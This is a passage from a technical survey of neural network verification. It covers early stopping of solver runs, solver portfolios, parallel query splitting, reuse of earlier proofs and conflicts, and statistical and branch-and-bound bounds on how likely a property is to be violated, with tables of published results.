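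| Oval21 (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 210 | 207 | 205 | 195 | 50.5 | 7.6 |
| Vision transformer (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 251 | 251 | 249 | 244 | 41.9 | 1.9 |
| SRI ResNet A (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 198 | 197 | 196 | 189 | 51.7 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 360 | 356 | 343 | 24.7 | 4.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 421 | 421 | 418 | 404 | 14.6 | 4.5 |

The method works best where many queries time out. On the Marabou benchmark, it cut running time by 95% and lost one verdict. On Conv Small, where only one query had timed out without it, it saved 16 minutes and lost ten verdicts. Kaulen, König and Hoos attribute such errors to a lack of training examples.

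The table adds up the results of all three solvers for each value of θ. Its last column divides the extra time by the number of extra verdicts, both relative to the row above.

| Setting | GPU-hours | Queries solved | Cost of each extra verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 66.5 | 12,842 | 19 seconds (average so far) |
| θ = 0.9 | 125 | 13,228 | 9 minutes |
| θ = 0.99 | 242 | 13,307 | 1.5 hours |
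| Full limit | 1,072 | 13,348 | 20 hours |

The last 41 verdicts, 0.3% of the total, took 20 GPU-hours each. Under the stopping rule, running to the full time limit makes sense only if a verdict is worth at least 20 GPU-hours. If a verdict were worth 15 GPU-minutes, θ = 0.9 would be the best of these four settings.

An alternative to early stopping is a shorter limit for every query, which needs no training. On the Marabou benchmark, the solvers finished only 11 to 15 queries after the first 10 seconds, so a flat 10-second limit for α,β-CROWN would have lost 11 to 15 verdicts and taken about an hour. Early stopping with θ = 0.5 took about as long and lost five. The advantage of early stopping can be much larger, as on Conv Big, where VeriNet solved 70 queries after the first 10 seconds. Early stopping with θ = 0.99 kept all 70 and halved the running time.

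### Training runs and new networks

The savings don't account for the time spent on the training runs. Kaulen, König and Hoos ran every query to the full limit once and then worked out from the records when their method would have stopped each run. They divided each benchmark into five parts and predicted the timeouts in each part with classifiers trained on the other four.

Someone with no earlier runs to train on would save much less time. On the Marabou benchmark, running 400 of the 500 queries to the full limit for training would take about 41 hours. The remaining 100 would then take half an hour instead of about ten hours, so the total time for all 500 would fall by 19%, compared with 95% for those 100 alone. Training each classifier takes only about 0.16 seconds. The method is worth using when many more queries about the same network follow the training runs.

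The results show that the classifiers' predictions carry over to new images on the same network, with the same solver and hardware. It is unknown how well the classifiers would work on a different network, because each benchmark in the study used a single network and each combination of benchmark and solver had its own classifiers.

Predictions of which runs are hopeless will probably be less reliable on a new network. The number of subproblems after 10 seconds depends on the size of the network and the speed of the GPU, so a value that indicates a hopeless run on one network may be normal on another. The most informative features also varied between solvers and benchmarks. Even retraining the same network may make the predictions less reliable, since longer training made the solver much slower at Airbus.

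The recorded data are enough to test whether the classifiers work on a new network, by training them on ten of the networks and predicting timeouts on the eleventh. Until someone runs this test, the cautious approach is to collect training runs for every new network. A user who reuses old classifiers could check them by letting a random sample of the runs flagged for stopping continue to the full time limit and counting how many finish.

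### Which verdicts go missing

Early stopping is riskier for hard queries than the overall loss of 0.3% suggests, because most verdicts arrive before the first checkpoint, when the method can't affect them. Among queries still running after 10 seconds, the classifiers wrongly stopped an average of 5% of those that the solver would have finished. For VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark, early stopping lost only eight of 176 verdicts, but those eight were 53% of the verdicts that took more than 10 seconds.

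Queries that take longer to solve are also more likely to be stopped by mistake, because they go through more checks. A query that needs 300 seconds has to pass about 30 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of stopping it by mistake, 26% of such queries would be stopped before they were solved. The real share is probably smaller, because checks on the same query are not independent.

These queries may matter most. Long searches are common when the true minimum margin is close to zero, meaning the network breaks the property or nearly does. The published counts combine proofs and counterexamples, so they don't show whether any of the 41 lost verdicts was a counterexample. For a safety-critical network, one missed counterexample could matter more than hundreds of missing proofs.

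The stopping rule can allow for this by giving each query its own V. A first pass with a low θ would settle most queries quickly, and the time saved could be used to rerun the important queries it stopped, with the full time limit. To make this possible, the log must record whether the classifier stopped a run or the run reached the limit.

A missing verdict can also affect other queries. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban study explanations of a classification, which are sets of input features that guarantee the label as long as they stay fixed. To find one, an algorithm uses the solver to check, one feature at a time, whether the feature can vary together with those already released without changing the label. In their nine-feature example, the solver proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary, finds a counterexample for feature 6 and times out on 7 and 9. The standard method then keeps 6, 7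 and 9 fixed, although 7 and 9 may have no effect on the label.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban instead record feature 7 as unknown and let it vary in the later queries. The solver then finds counterexamples for both features 8 and 9, so how one timeout is handled changes the verdicts on two other features. In a chain of queries like this, the early ones should probably have longer time limits than the late ones.

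## Running solvers in parallel, choosing among them and reusing work

A portfolio starts several complete solvers on the same query at once, rather than running stages one after another as a pipeline does. It takes the first definite verdict and stops the other solvers. Evaluating a portfolio requires measuring both elapsed time, which is how long the user waits, and computing time, which is the total over all processors.

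The table shows invented running times for two solvers with a limit of 600 seconds per query.

| Query | Solver A alone (s) | Solver B alone (s) | Both in parallel: elapsed (s) | Both in parallel: computing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 300 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | over 600 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | over 600 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,013 | 926 | 39 | 78 |

Each solver alone solves three of the four queries and takes more than 900 seconds. Run in parallel, they solve all four in 39 seconds of elapsed time and 78 seconds of total computing time.

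Running k solvers on k processors uses k times the computing time of the fastest solver on each query. A two-solver portfolio therefore uses less computing time than A alone only if B is more than twice as fast as A on that query. In the example, the portfolio doubles the computing time on queries 1 and 3, from 13 to 26 seconds, but saves almost 950 seconds on the other two.

The solvers can also take turns on a single processor. If B takes over whenever A hasn't finished after 10 seconds, the four queries take 5, 16, 8 and 30 seconds, or 59 in total. This uses less processor time than the parallel run, but switching at 10 seconds works so well only because the solving times are known in advance.

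Someone with many queries could instead use a second processor to run the same solver on a different query. This roughly halves the elapsed time without increasing total computation, so a portfolio is worth using only if it does better.

### Evidence that solvers complement each other

König tested eight complete solvers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10, with 100 robustness queries per network. Five solvers each ran on a single processor core, and three ran on a GPU. All used default settings and had a limit of one hour per query. The main comparison used a radius of 0.012.

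A solver's marginal contribution to a portfolio is the number of queries that only it solves. This shows what the solver adds, which the total number of queries it finishes does not. But if two solvers are nearly identical, both have a marginal contribution close to zero, even though the portfolio needs one of them. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging what a solver adds over every order in which the solvers could join. In the invented example, A adds three queries if it joins first and one if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2.

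The next table gives the results for ReLU networks, with 2,500 queries per dataset. König calculated the contributions separately for the two types of hardware.

| Solver | Hardware | Digits: solved | Digits: only this solver | Digits: Shapley value | CIFAR-10: solved | CIFAR-10: only this solver | CIFAR-10: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 618 | 841 | 31 | 330 |
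| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 600 | 76 | 8 | 28 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 312 | 400 | 0 | 117 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 265 | 915 | 119 | 411 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 118 | 307 | 0 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 966 | 1,828 | 7 | 693 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 903 | 1,639 | 20 | 604 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 440 | 2,332 | 250 | 1,066 |

On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN solved the most queries but had a marginal contribution of zero, because at least one of the other two GPU solvers also solved each of those queries. Neurify solved fewer than half as many queries as VeriNet but had the largest marginal contribution of the CPU solvers.

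A fair test of a portfolio gives it the same total computing time as a single solver. König paired the two best CPU solvers on each dataset and gave each solver 30 minutes instead of an hour. On the digits, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 queries, only 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone. These gains of 1% and 5% are much smaller than the invented example might suggest.

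Some of the differences between solvers come from software compatibility. Neurify failed with an error on 1,000 of the digit queries, mostly because it couldn't read the input format. On CIFAR-10, every CPU solver stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries. BaDNB's 250 unique verdicts may also be partly due to unexplained errors from the other two GPU solvers. A portfolio protects against such failures, but fixing the file format might do the same with less computing.

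Most of the CIFAR-10 verdicts were also refutations. They accounted for 946 of the 972 queries that at least one CPU solver settled, and 2,262 of the 2,364 that at least one GPU solver settled. An attack run first would probably refute many of these queries before they reached the solvers. The digit results better show how solvers complement each other on proofs, since more than 90% of the verdicts there were proofs.

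The best combination also depends on the radius. Over nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou solved 784 queries on digit images that no other CPU solver could, the largest marginal contribution of the five CPU solvers. It was weak at small radii but competitive or better at large ones.

### Processors and GPUs together

GPUs cost more to rent, so König also compared the solvers on an equal budget. At the cloud prices he used, a GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as a small CPU machine, which cut the GPU solvers' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the digit queries, two fewer than with the full hour and far more than VeriNet solved in an hour. But on digit networks that use tanh instead of ReLU, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 319. König treats the comparison as illustrative because it depends on the machines and prices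 chosen.

In König's reanalysis of the 2022 competition results, by contrast, α,β-CROWN dominated the other two GPU solvers, neither of which had any marginal contribution. A portfolio of the three would have used up to three times the computing for the same verdicts. König attributes the difference to the benchmarks, since the competition covered 17 image classifiers and his own study covered 79. The solvers' developers had also adapted their tools to the competition's networks, which may have removed many of the errors that separated the solvers in his study.

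Marabou was still useful in that competition. On convolutional and residual networks, it solved 36 queries that no other tool solved, although it solved only 122 in total, compared with 312 for α,β-CROWN.

Pairing a GPU solver with a CPU solver may work better than pairing two GPU solvers. A GPU solver normally uses the whole GPU for one query, so two on the same GPU slow each other down by competing for memory and computing power. Running them together may be no better than running them in turn. A CPU solver can use processor cores that would otherwise be idle.

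### One solver with several settings

A portfolio can also consist of copies of one solver with different settings. König built such portfolios for MIPVerify and Venus, two verifiers that pass a mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi, by varying 62 of Gurobi's settings. One configuration was 500 times faster than the default on one query but timed out on another that the default could solve, so no single configuration was good enough.

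A program called Hydra searches for configurations and adds them to the portfolio one at a time. For each query, it scores a candidate using either the candidate's running time or the current portfolio's, whichever is shorter. A candidate is therefore not penalized for being slow on queries that the portfolio already handles well.

König tested MIPVerify on a digit classifier trained for robustness, with 38,400 seconds of computing per query however many cores shared the work.

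| Set-up | Cores | Limit (elapsed s) | Timeouts | Penalised average (CPU s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 32 | 1,200 | 21.29% | 39,772 |
| Default settings | 4 | 9,600 | 17.74% | 22,065 |
| Default settings | 1 | 38,400 | 17.66% | 20,117 |
| Portfolio of four configurations | 4 | 9,600 | 14.96% | 8,478 |

Running Gurobi on 32 cores shortens the wait but wastes computation, as seen in its higher timeout rate. König reports that the portfolio was on average 4.7 times faster than the 32-core default. It was only 2.4 times faster than the single-core default.

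Even that factor mostly reflects the additional queries that the portfolio solved. The average counts each timeout as ten times the time limit and covers only queries that at least one set-up solved. The single-core default timed out on 378 queries that the portfolio solved, and those timeouts make up more than 80% of the default's average. The portfolio also failed to solve 108 queries that the default solved, which is the risk of giving each configuration only a quarter of the computing time.

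Venus gained more, with timeouts falling from 9.76% to 6.10% on the same classifier and from 1.63% to 0.58% on another digit network. On ACAS Xu they fell from 1.75% to 1.17%, a difference of one query. Running in parallel doesn't explain the whole gain, because König also switched off Venus's own cuts for these portfolios and let Gurobi's settings control them instead.

Finding the configurations took 192 hours, plus time for validation. Spending that long makes sense for many similar queries, but hardly for a few dozen.

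### Choosing one solver

Instead of running every solver, a verifier can predict which will be fastest and run only that one. A perfect predictor would solve the four invented queries in 39 seconds of computing time, half of what the portfolio uses. But choosing B for query 3 would take 600 seconds and produce no verdict. König ran all the configurations in parallel because a reliable predictor needs a lot of training data and can still choose badly.

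Simple rules may be enough to choose a solver where performance differs greatly, such as trying VeriNet first on tanh digit networks. A more cautious rule would give the chosen solver most of the time and a second solver a short run in case the first fails. When no solver can finish a query, a portfolio wastes compute on every solver it runs, so stopping early saves more than it would with a single solver.

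### Splitting one query across many processors

Another way to use several processors is to divide the query itself. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm called Split-and-Conquer, which they built into Marabou:

1. Split the query into N₀ parts and put them in a queue, each with a time limit T₀.
2. Let every free processor take a part from the queue and run the solver on it.
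3. If the solver finds a counterexample, stop with "refuted".
4. If it proves the property on the part, discard the part.
5. If it reaches the limit, split the part into N smaller ones and queue them with a limit F times as long.
6. When no parts are left, return "proved".

In the main experiments, N₀ was the number of processors, N was 4 and F was 1.5. Easy parts finish quickly, and the algorithm splits only those that turn out to be hard.

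Each timeout wastes a solver call, but the share of such calls is limited when the property holds. Let t be the number of calls that time out. Every call works either on one of the N₀ initial parts or on one of the N parts that a timeout creates, so the total number of calls is N₀ + Nt. The share that times out is

t / (N₀ + Nt) < t / (Nt) = 1/N,

for any t above zero. With eight initial parts, N = 4 and ten timeouts, there are 48 calls, and 21% of them time out. Wu and colleagues count the original query as one more call that timed out, so their version of the result also requires N to be no larger than N₀. If the property is false, the search may stop while parts are still waiting, and the limit need not hold.

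The result measures the number of calls, and the share of time wasted can be much higher. For example, if the ten timeouts take 30 seconds each and the other 38 calls take one second each, the timeouts account for 300 of the 338 seconds.

The parts should also be about equally hard. If one split produces parts that take 10 and 300 seconds and another produces parts that take 150 and 160, both need 310 seconds of computing time, but on two processors the first finishes in 300 seconds and the second in 160. To find balanced splits, Wu and colleagues use the polarity of an unstable neuron, which is (l + u)/(u − l) for an input between l and u. A polarity near zero means the input range is roughly centered on zero, so neither side of the split is likely to be much harder than the other.

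The experiments allowed each query up to an hour of elapsed time. The full version in the table splits the inputs for ACAS Xu and neurons for the image networks. It also runs short tests that fix some neurons in advance and uses polarity to decide which case to try first.

| Version of Marabou | Cores | ACAS Xu (180 queries) | Aircraft taxiing (200) | Digits (300) | All (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
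| No splitting across processors | 1 | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Splits the inputs | 8 | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Splits neurons | 8 | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Full version | 8 | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |

Splitting the inputs worked poorly on images again, making Marabou worse even with eight cores instead of one. Splitting neurons solved 19% more queries than the single-core version. For a large batch, it would probably be better to run a separate query on each of the eight cores. Split-and-Conquer is most useful when only a few hard queries remain or someone needs an answer soon. On five hard ACAS Xu queries, it kept getting faster even beyond a hundred cloud workers.

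### Reusing work for a narrower query

Many tasks generate a series of similar queries about one network, and solvers usually start each from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps the combinations of active and inactive neurons that an earlier search has ruled out and reuses them in later queries. BICCOS applies such results to other parts of the same query.

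In the small network with t = 2.5, the search proved that no counterexample has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive. This remains true if the box shrinks or t rises, but it can fail if the box grows. When both inputs may range from −2 to 2, the point (2, 2) gives z₁ = 4, z₂ = 0 and y = 4, which violates the property. A new query can reuse such conflicts if all its inputs lie within the old X and it allows every output that the old query allowed.

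When searching for the largest radius at which a classifier is robust, a verifier can reuse conflicts only from queries at larger radii. Suppose it refutes robustness at 0.08, proves it at 0.04 and then tries 0.06. The third query can reuse conflicts from the first but not from the second, whose proof covers a smaller neighbourhood. On a digit network, reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of images with a completed search from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

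Reuse suits splitting better, because every part lies within the query it came from. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries from a spacecraft docking problem, with an initial time limit of 5 seconds that grew by a factor of 1.5 after each split. Reuse cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. A Split-and-Conquer call that times out can therefore still speed up later calls, if the solver passes them the cases it has already ruled out.

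The method barely shortened explanations of classifications. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse, and for those images the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 features.

### Reusing splits after the network changes

Conflicts are not safe to reuse after retraining, because they depend on the network's weights, but the splits can still be useful. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that starts the search on an updated network from the final cases of the old search. IVAN computes new bounds for every case, so an outdated split can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

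For the small network with t = 2.5, the original search computed five bounds and ended with three cases. After a slight change to the weights, a verifier could start with those three cases and would need only three bounds if all three still proved the property. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds in the original search. In an example from Ugare and colleagues, the original search computed nine bounds. Reusing its final cases reduced this to five, and also removing the poor splits reduced it to three.

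IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than verifying the new network from scratch on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 3.8 times faster on ACAS Xu, where the largest speedup was 43 times. The old and new networks must have the same architecture. Ugare and colleagues prove that the searches on the two networks split in exactly the same way if the weights change little enough, and they found that the searches were similar after practical updates such as rounding the weights. Longer training may change a network far more, so the speedup could be smaller.

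### Sharing proofs between fast bound computations

Proof sharing reuses part of a fast proof. The verifier stores a template, a set of ranges for the neurons in some middle layer. It has already shown that values within these ranges lead only to acceptable outputs. If a later query's ranges at that layer fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

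Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, work out when this saves time. Suppose a network has L layers that take equally long, the template is at layer k, and a share ρ of the queries fits inside it. Then sharing saves time if

ρ(L − k)/L > the time spent building and checking templates,

with the right-hand side averaged over the queries and measured as a share of one full bound computation. For a seven-layer network with a template at layer 3 and ρ = 0.5, the left-hand side is 2/7, or about 29%. A later layer usually gives a higher ρ but leaves fewer layers to skip.

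Unstable neurons limit how general a template can be. A neuron that is unstable in any query the template covers must also be unstable in the template. When different neurons are unstable in different queries, a template that covers all the queries has so many unstable neurons that its bounds are probably too loose to prove anything.

Das and colleagues tested an existing method, which always places one template at each of two fixed layers, on robustness to changes in a few pixels. With one way of generating the queries, it was up to 1.91 times faster than using no templates on some networks, but up to 14% slower on others. Their tool, FastCert, tries 200 sample queries per image, then chooses the layers and number of templates, or uses none. It was 1.13 times faster on average than the fixed method and mostly avoided the slowdowns.

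Proof sharing speeds up only the fast bounds, and it saves little time per query. In the experiments, a network's 750,000 queries typically took about 5,000 seconds without templates, or about 7 milliseconds each. Proof sharing is therefore worth considering for very large batches of similar queries, but it doesn't help with queries that the fast bounds leave unknown.

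## Statistical bounds for what neither proof nor search settles

For queries that are still unknown after the attack, the fast bounds and the complete solver, random samples can bound how likely a violation is when the input comes from a stated probability distribution D over X. This is a weaker question than whether any input in X violates the property. The answer has the form "under D, a violation has probability at most p, with confidence 1 − δ". It must state D, p and the confidence level. Without D in particular, p has no meaning, because the same violating inputs can be common under one distribution and almost impossible under another.

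The verdict on the original query remains "unknown", and the bound is additional information.

### The zero-failure bound

Let q be the true probability that an input drawn from D violates the property. If we draw n inputs independently and run the network on each, all of them satisfy the property with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The larger q is, the less likely this becomes, and the probability falls to δ when

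q = 1 − δ^(1/n).

Call this value p. If q is larger than p, a clean sample has a probability of less than δ. Someone who claims "q is at most p" after every clean sample of size n will therefore make a false claim with probability at most δ. Since 1 − q is never more than e^(−q), a slightly larger but simpler bound also holds:

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n. A clean sample of 3,000 inputs gives a bound of 0.001, and a bound of one in a million takes three million inputs. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many samples, while making p ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

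The formula doesn't depend on the network's size, so the bound can be computed for networks far too large for any solver. The 95% is how often the procedure gives a correct bound. It is not the probability that q is below p for this particular network, which would also depend on how common bad networks are.

A bound on q can be correct even when the property is false. In the two-neuron network with t = 1.999, 3,000 uniform draws miss every violation about 47% of the time. We would then report that q is at most 0.001, which is correct, since q is about 0.00025.

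### When some samples fail

One violation among the samples refutes the query, but the failure rate can still matter, for example when comparing two versions of a network or when the requirement itself allows some failures. If k of n independent samples fail, the exact binomial interval runs from p_L to p_U, where

probability of k or fewer failures, if q were p_U, = δ/2,

probability of k or more failures, if q were p_L, = δ/2.

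The probability of exactly i failures is C(n, i)·qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of n. A computer solves both equations quickly. With two failures in 3,000 samples, the 95% interval runs from 0.00008 to 0.0024.

If only an upper limit is needed, the first equation can use all of δ instead of half. At 95% confidence and 3,000 samples, one failure gives an upper limit of 0.0016, two give 0.0021 and five give 0.0035. With no failures, the equation becomes (1 − p_U)ⁿ = δ, which is the zero-failure bound.

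### Which samples count

Both formulas assume that the samples are independent draws from D and that we choose n in advance. Inputs that an attack finds by following gradients aren't independent draws from D, because their positions depend on the network. Sobol points aren't either, because each point's position depends on the others.

PGD's random starting points are an exception. They are valid samples for a uniform D if the attack picks them uniformly from X and runs the network on a fixed number of them. With the 10,000 starts that α,β-CROWN's developers use on ACAS Xu, a failed attack also gives an upper limit of 0.0003 under the uniform distribution. With 64 starts, the limit is 0.046, which is much less useful.

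Adding samples until the result supports the claim invalidates the bound. Suppose we want to claim that q is at most 0.001, and the true value is just above that. We draw 3,000 samples and make the claim if none fails. Otherwise, we continue to 4,750 samples in total and allow one failure, then to 6,300 and allow two. Each of these results would justify the claim at 95% confidence if we had planned that sample size from the start. With three chances to make the claim, however, the probability of a false claim rises from 5% to about 9%. If we instead discard each set of 3,000 samples that contains a failure and draw a new set, that probability reaches about 40% after ten attempts.

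A tester who wants several chances to stop can divide δ among them, using δ/3 for each of three planned checks. The same correction works for many queries. If we compute a 95% bound for each of 1,000 queries, as many as 50 could be false on average. If we use δ/1,000 for each query instead, the bounds all hold at once with 95% confidence, and each query needs only about 3.3 times as many samples.

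### Combining proofs with samples

An unfinished proof can make sampling more efficient. Suppose a solver has proved the property on part of X, and that D gives this part a probability of v. Now draw samples only from the remainder, following D restricted to it, and let u be the resulting upper limit on the failure rate there. A violation requires an input from the remainder that also fails, so

q ≤ (1 − v)·u.

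If v = 0.95 and 3,000 samples from the remainder are clean, u is about 0.001 and the combined bound is about 0.00005, at 95% confidence. Reaching the same bound by sampling from all of X would take about 60,000 clean samples. In general, the proofs reduce the number of samples needed by a factor of 1/(1 − v).

We get this saving only if we can sample the remainder efficiently. The simplest method is to draw from D and discard every input that falls in the proved part. When v = 0.95, this takes 20 draws on average to get one usable sample, although the network has to run only on the usable ones. If the remainder is a list of boxes and D is uniform, we can avoid the wasted draws by picking a box with probability proportional to its volume and then a random point inside it.

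This works best with solvers that split the input box. A solver that splits neurons divides X into regions according to which neurons are active. To find an input's region, we would have to run at least part of the network, which removes much of the saving. We would also have to estimate v, because the probability of such a region is hard to calculate. We cannot use the share of subproblems the solver has closed in place of v, because some subproblems cover far more of the probability than others.

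### Symbolic analysis with importance sampling

Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue for combining symbolic analysis with sampling. Because training is a random process, they consider it very unlikely that a trained network behaves correctly on every possible input, and they conclude that the properties we check should be probabilistic. Sampling alone may need a prohibitive number of samples when violations are rare, and they expect symbolic analysis of the network to reduce that number.

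Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, turn this into an algorithm for a property of pairs of inputs. Two inputs x and x′ are drawn independently from D. If they are within a distance r of each other, their outputs should be at most k times as far apart as the inputs, with high probability:

Pr( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε.

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one chosen input, whereas this property covers the whole distribution. The algorithm has five steps:

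1. Place two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to the doubled network.
2. Work backwards from the outputs that break the inequality, using approximations that never lose a violating pair. The result is a set of polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, that together contain every violation.
3. Sample pairs inside each polyhedron, and reject those more than r apart.
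4. Test the remaining pairs, and estimate how much each polyhedron contributes to the violation probability.
5. Add the estimates, and return "true" if the total is at most ε.

Step 4 uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a convenient density g instead of D's own density d and corrects for the difference with weights:

estimate of q = (1/n) × the sum of d(x)/g(x) over the violating samples.

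In the two-neuron network with t = 1.999, suppose the analysis has excluded everything except the strip where x₁ is at least 0.99. This strip has a probability of 0.5% under a uniform D, and about one in twenty of its points violates the property. If we sample uniformly inside the strip, we need 59 draws for a 95% chance of finding a violation, compared with about 12,000 draws from the whole square. Weighting each violation by 0.005 keeps the estimate correct.

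Step 5 of the algorithm compares an estimate with ε but attaches no confidence level to it, which is a serious flaw. If only ten samples were drawn and all were clean, the estimate would be zero and the algorithm would return "true". Sampling from D restricted to the polyhedra and applying the combined bound would fix this. A correct estimate must also divide by the probability that two draws are within r of each other, which the published steps don't show.

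Rejecting distant pairs may also waste most of the samples. If a network has five inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1, and two points count as close when no coordinate differs by more than 0.1, only about one pair in 113,000 is close. Drawing x′ near x and correcting for this with weights would help. Mangal and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well their polyhedra would work on networks of realistic size.

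### Branch and bound for probabilities

Branch and bound can limit the violation probability without any sampling, and its limits are certain. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input space into boxes and add up the probabilities of those they can decide. In terms of the violation probability q, the method works as follows:

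1. Start with the whole input space as one box and with 0 ≤ q ≤ 1.
2. Select the undecided boxes that have the highest probability under D.
3. Use CROWN to compute a lower and an upper limit on the margin in each box.
4. If the whole box satisfies the property, subtract its probability from the upper limit on q. If the whole box violates it, add its probability to the lower limit.
5. Split the remaining boxes and return to step 2, until the limits on q are tight enough.

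This search continues past the first counterexample, where an ordinary solver would stop, because it has to measure how much of the space violates the property. The table shows three boxes for the two-neuron network with t = 1.5 and a uniform D.

| Box | Limits on y | Result | Probability of the box | Limits on q so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ from −1 to 0, any x₂ | 0 to 1.33 | Satisfies | 50% | 0 to 50% |
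| x₁ from 0 to 0.5, x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.33 | Satisfies | 12.5% | 0 to 37.5% |
| x₁ from 0.8 to 1, x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 2 | Violates | 5% | 5% to 37.5% |

The true value is about 14%, and smaller boxes would bring both limits closer to it. Boetius and colleagues prove that the limits are valid at every step. They also prove that the limits converge to q if the search eventually splits every dimension and reaches every box, and if inputs with a margin of exactly zero have zero probability. The method can therefore decide whether q is at most some threshold, unless q equals the threshold exactly. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and the paper leaves rounding errors to future work.

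The method computed bounds on the share of inputs that violate one ACAS Xu safety property. The next table compares these bounds with the exact share from ProVe_SLR and the upper bound from ε-ProVe, which holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0.00–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| Limits after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0.00–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
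| Limits after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| Exact share (ProVe_SLR) | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for the exact share | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |
| Upper limit from ε-ProVe | 3.61% | 0.73% | 4.52% |
| Time for ε-ProVe | 65 s | 20 s | 57 s |

On two of the three networks, the method took ten seconds to find a guaranteed upper bound lower than the one ε-ProVe gives with 99.9% confidence. In 13 of a larger set of 36 cases, it produced a tighter bound than ε-ProVe in less time. The exact calculations took hours, even on more powerful hardware.

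Certainty still takes much more computation than plain sampling. On network 4,3, about 5,500 uniform draws would give a 95% interval as narrow as the one-hour limits, and a network of this size processes that many inputs in a fraction of a second. About 15,000 draws would reduce the risk of error from 5% to 0.1% at the same width, so the hour of computation is worthwhile only if even that smaller risk is unacceptable.

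Combining the two would work better than using either alone. After one minute on network 4,3, the undecided boxes have a total probability of 2.26% − 0.61% = 1.65%. Drawing 3,000 samples from only these boxes would then estimate q to within about 0.03 percentage points at 95% confidence. Plain sampling would need roughly 600,000 samples for the same precision.

Some requirements are probabilistic. Boetius and colleagues give the example of a network for hiring or credit decisions that might have to approve members of a disadvantaged group at least 80% as often as members of an advantaged one. No single applicant can violate such a requirement, so it doesn't fit the usual form of a query. Their method bounds each probability in the ratio separately and refines the bounds until they are tight enough to decide whether the requirement holds.

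The method's main limit is the number of inputs. On an income-prediction task, it took less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. Network size made little difference in a test with four inputs, even at 10,000 neurons, though Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks may not have learned anything more complicated. Splitting neurons works better than splitting inputs on image networks, but here it would produce regions whose probabilities take a lot of computation to find.

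D must also allow a direct calculation of the probability of a box. Independent variables, mixtures of simple distributions and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from simpler conditional ones, all qualify. A correlated normal distribution also works if a linear layer in front of the network creates the correlations. No comparable formula exists for the distribution of photographs that a camera will take.

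### Conformal prediction of output sets

NNV's conformal prediction mode only needs to run the network on samples, and it constructs a set that contains most of the network's outputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the earlier version of the method, which works as follows:

1. Draw training inputs from D and fit a small ReLU network g, called a surrogate, that imitates the real network f.
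2. Use NNV's ordinary proof methods to compute a set that contains every output of g on X.
3. Draw m fresh inputs from D, called the calibration set, and measure the error f(x) − g(x) on each.
4. Give each error a score for its size, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. Take the score at position ℓ, close to the top of the list, and build a box that holds every error with a score up to that value.
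5. Enlarge the output set of g by this box in every direction.

If the enlarged set lies inside Y, NNV returns "unsat". But the set may omit some outputs, so this result is not a proof, and a pipeline should record it separately from proofs.

The guarantee has two levels. With a certain confidence over the choice of calibration inputs, a new input from D has an output inside the set with probability at least 1 − ε. The confidence is

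1 − (the probability of at most m − ℓ successes in m independent trials, each with success probability ε).

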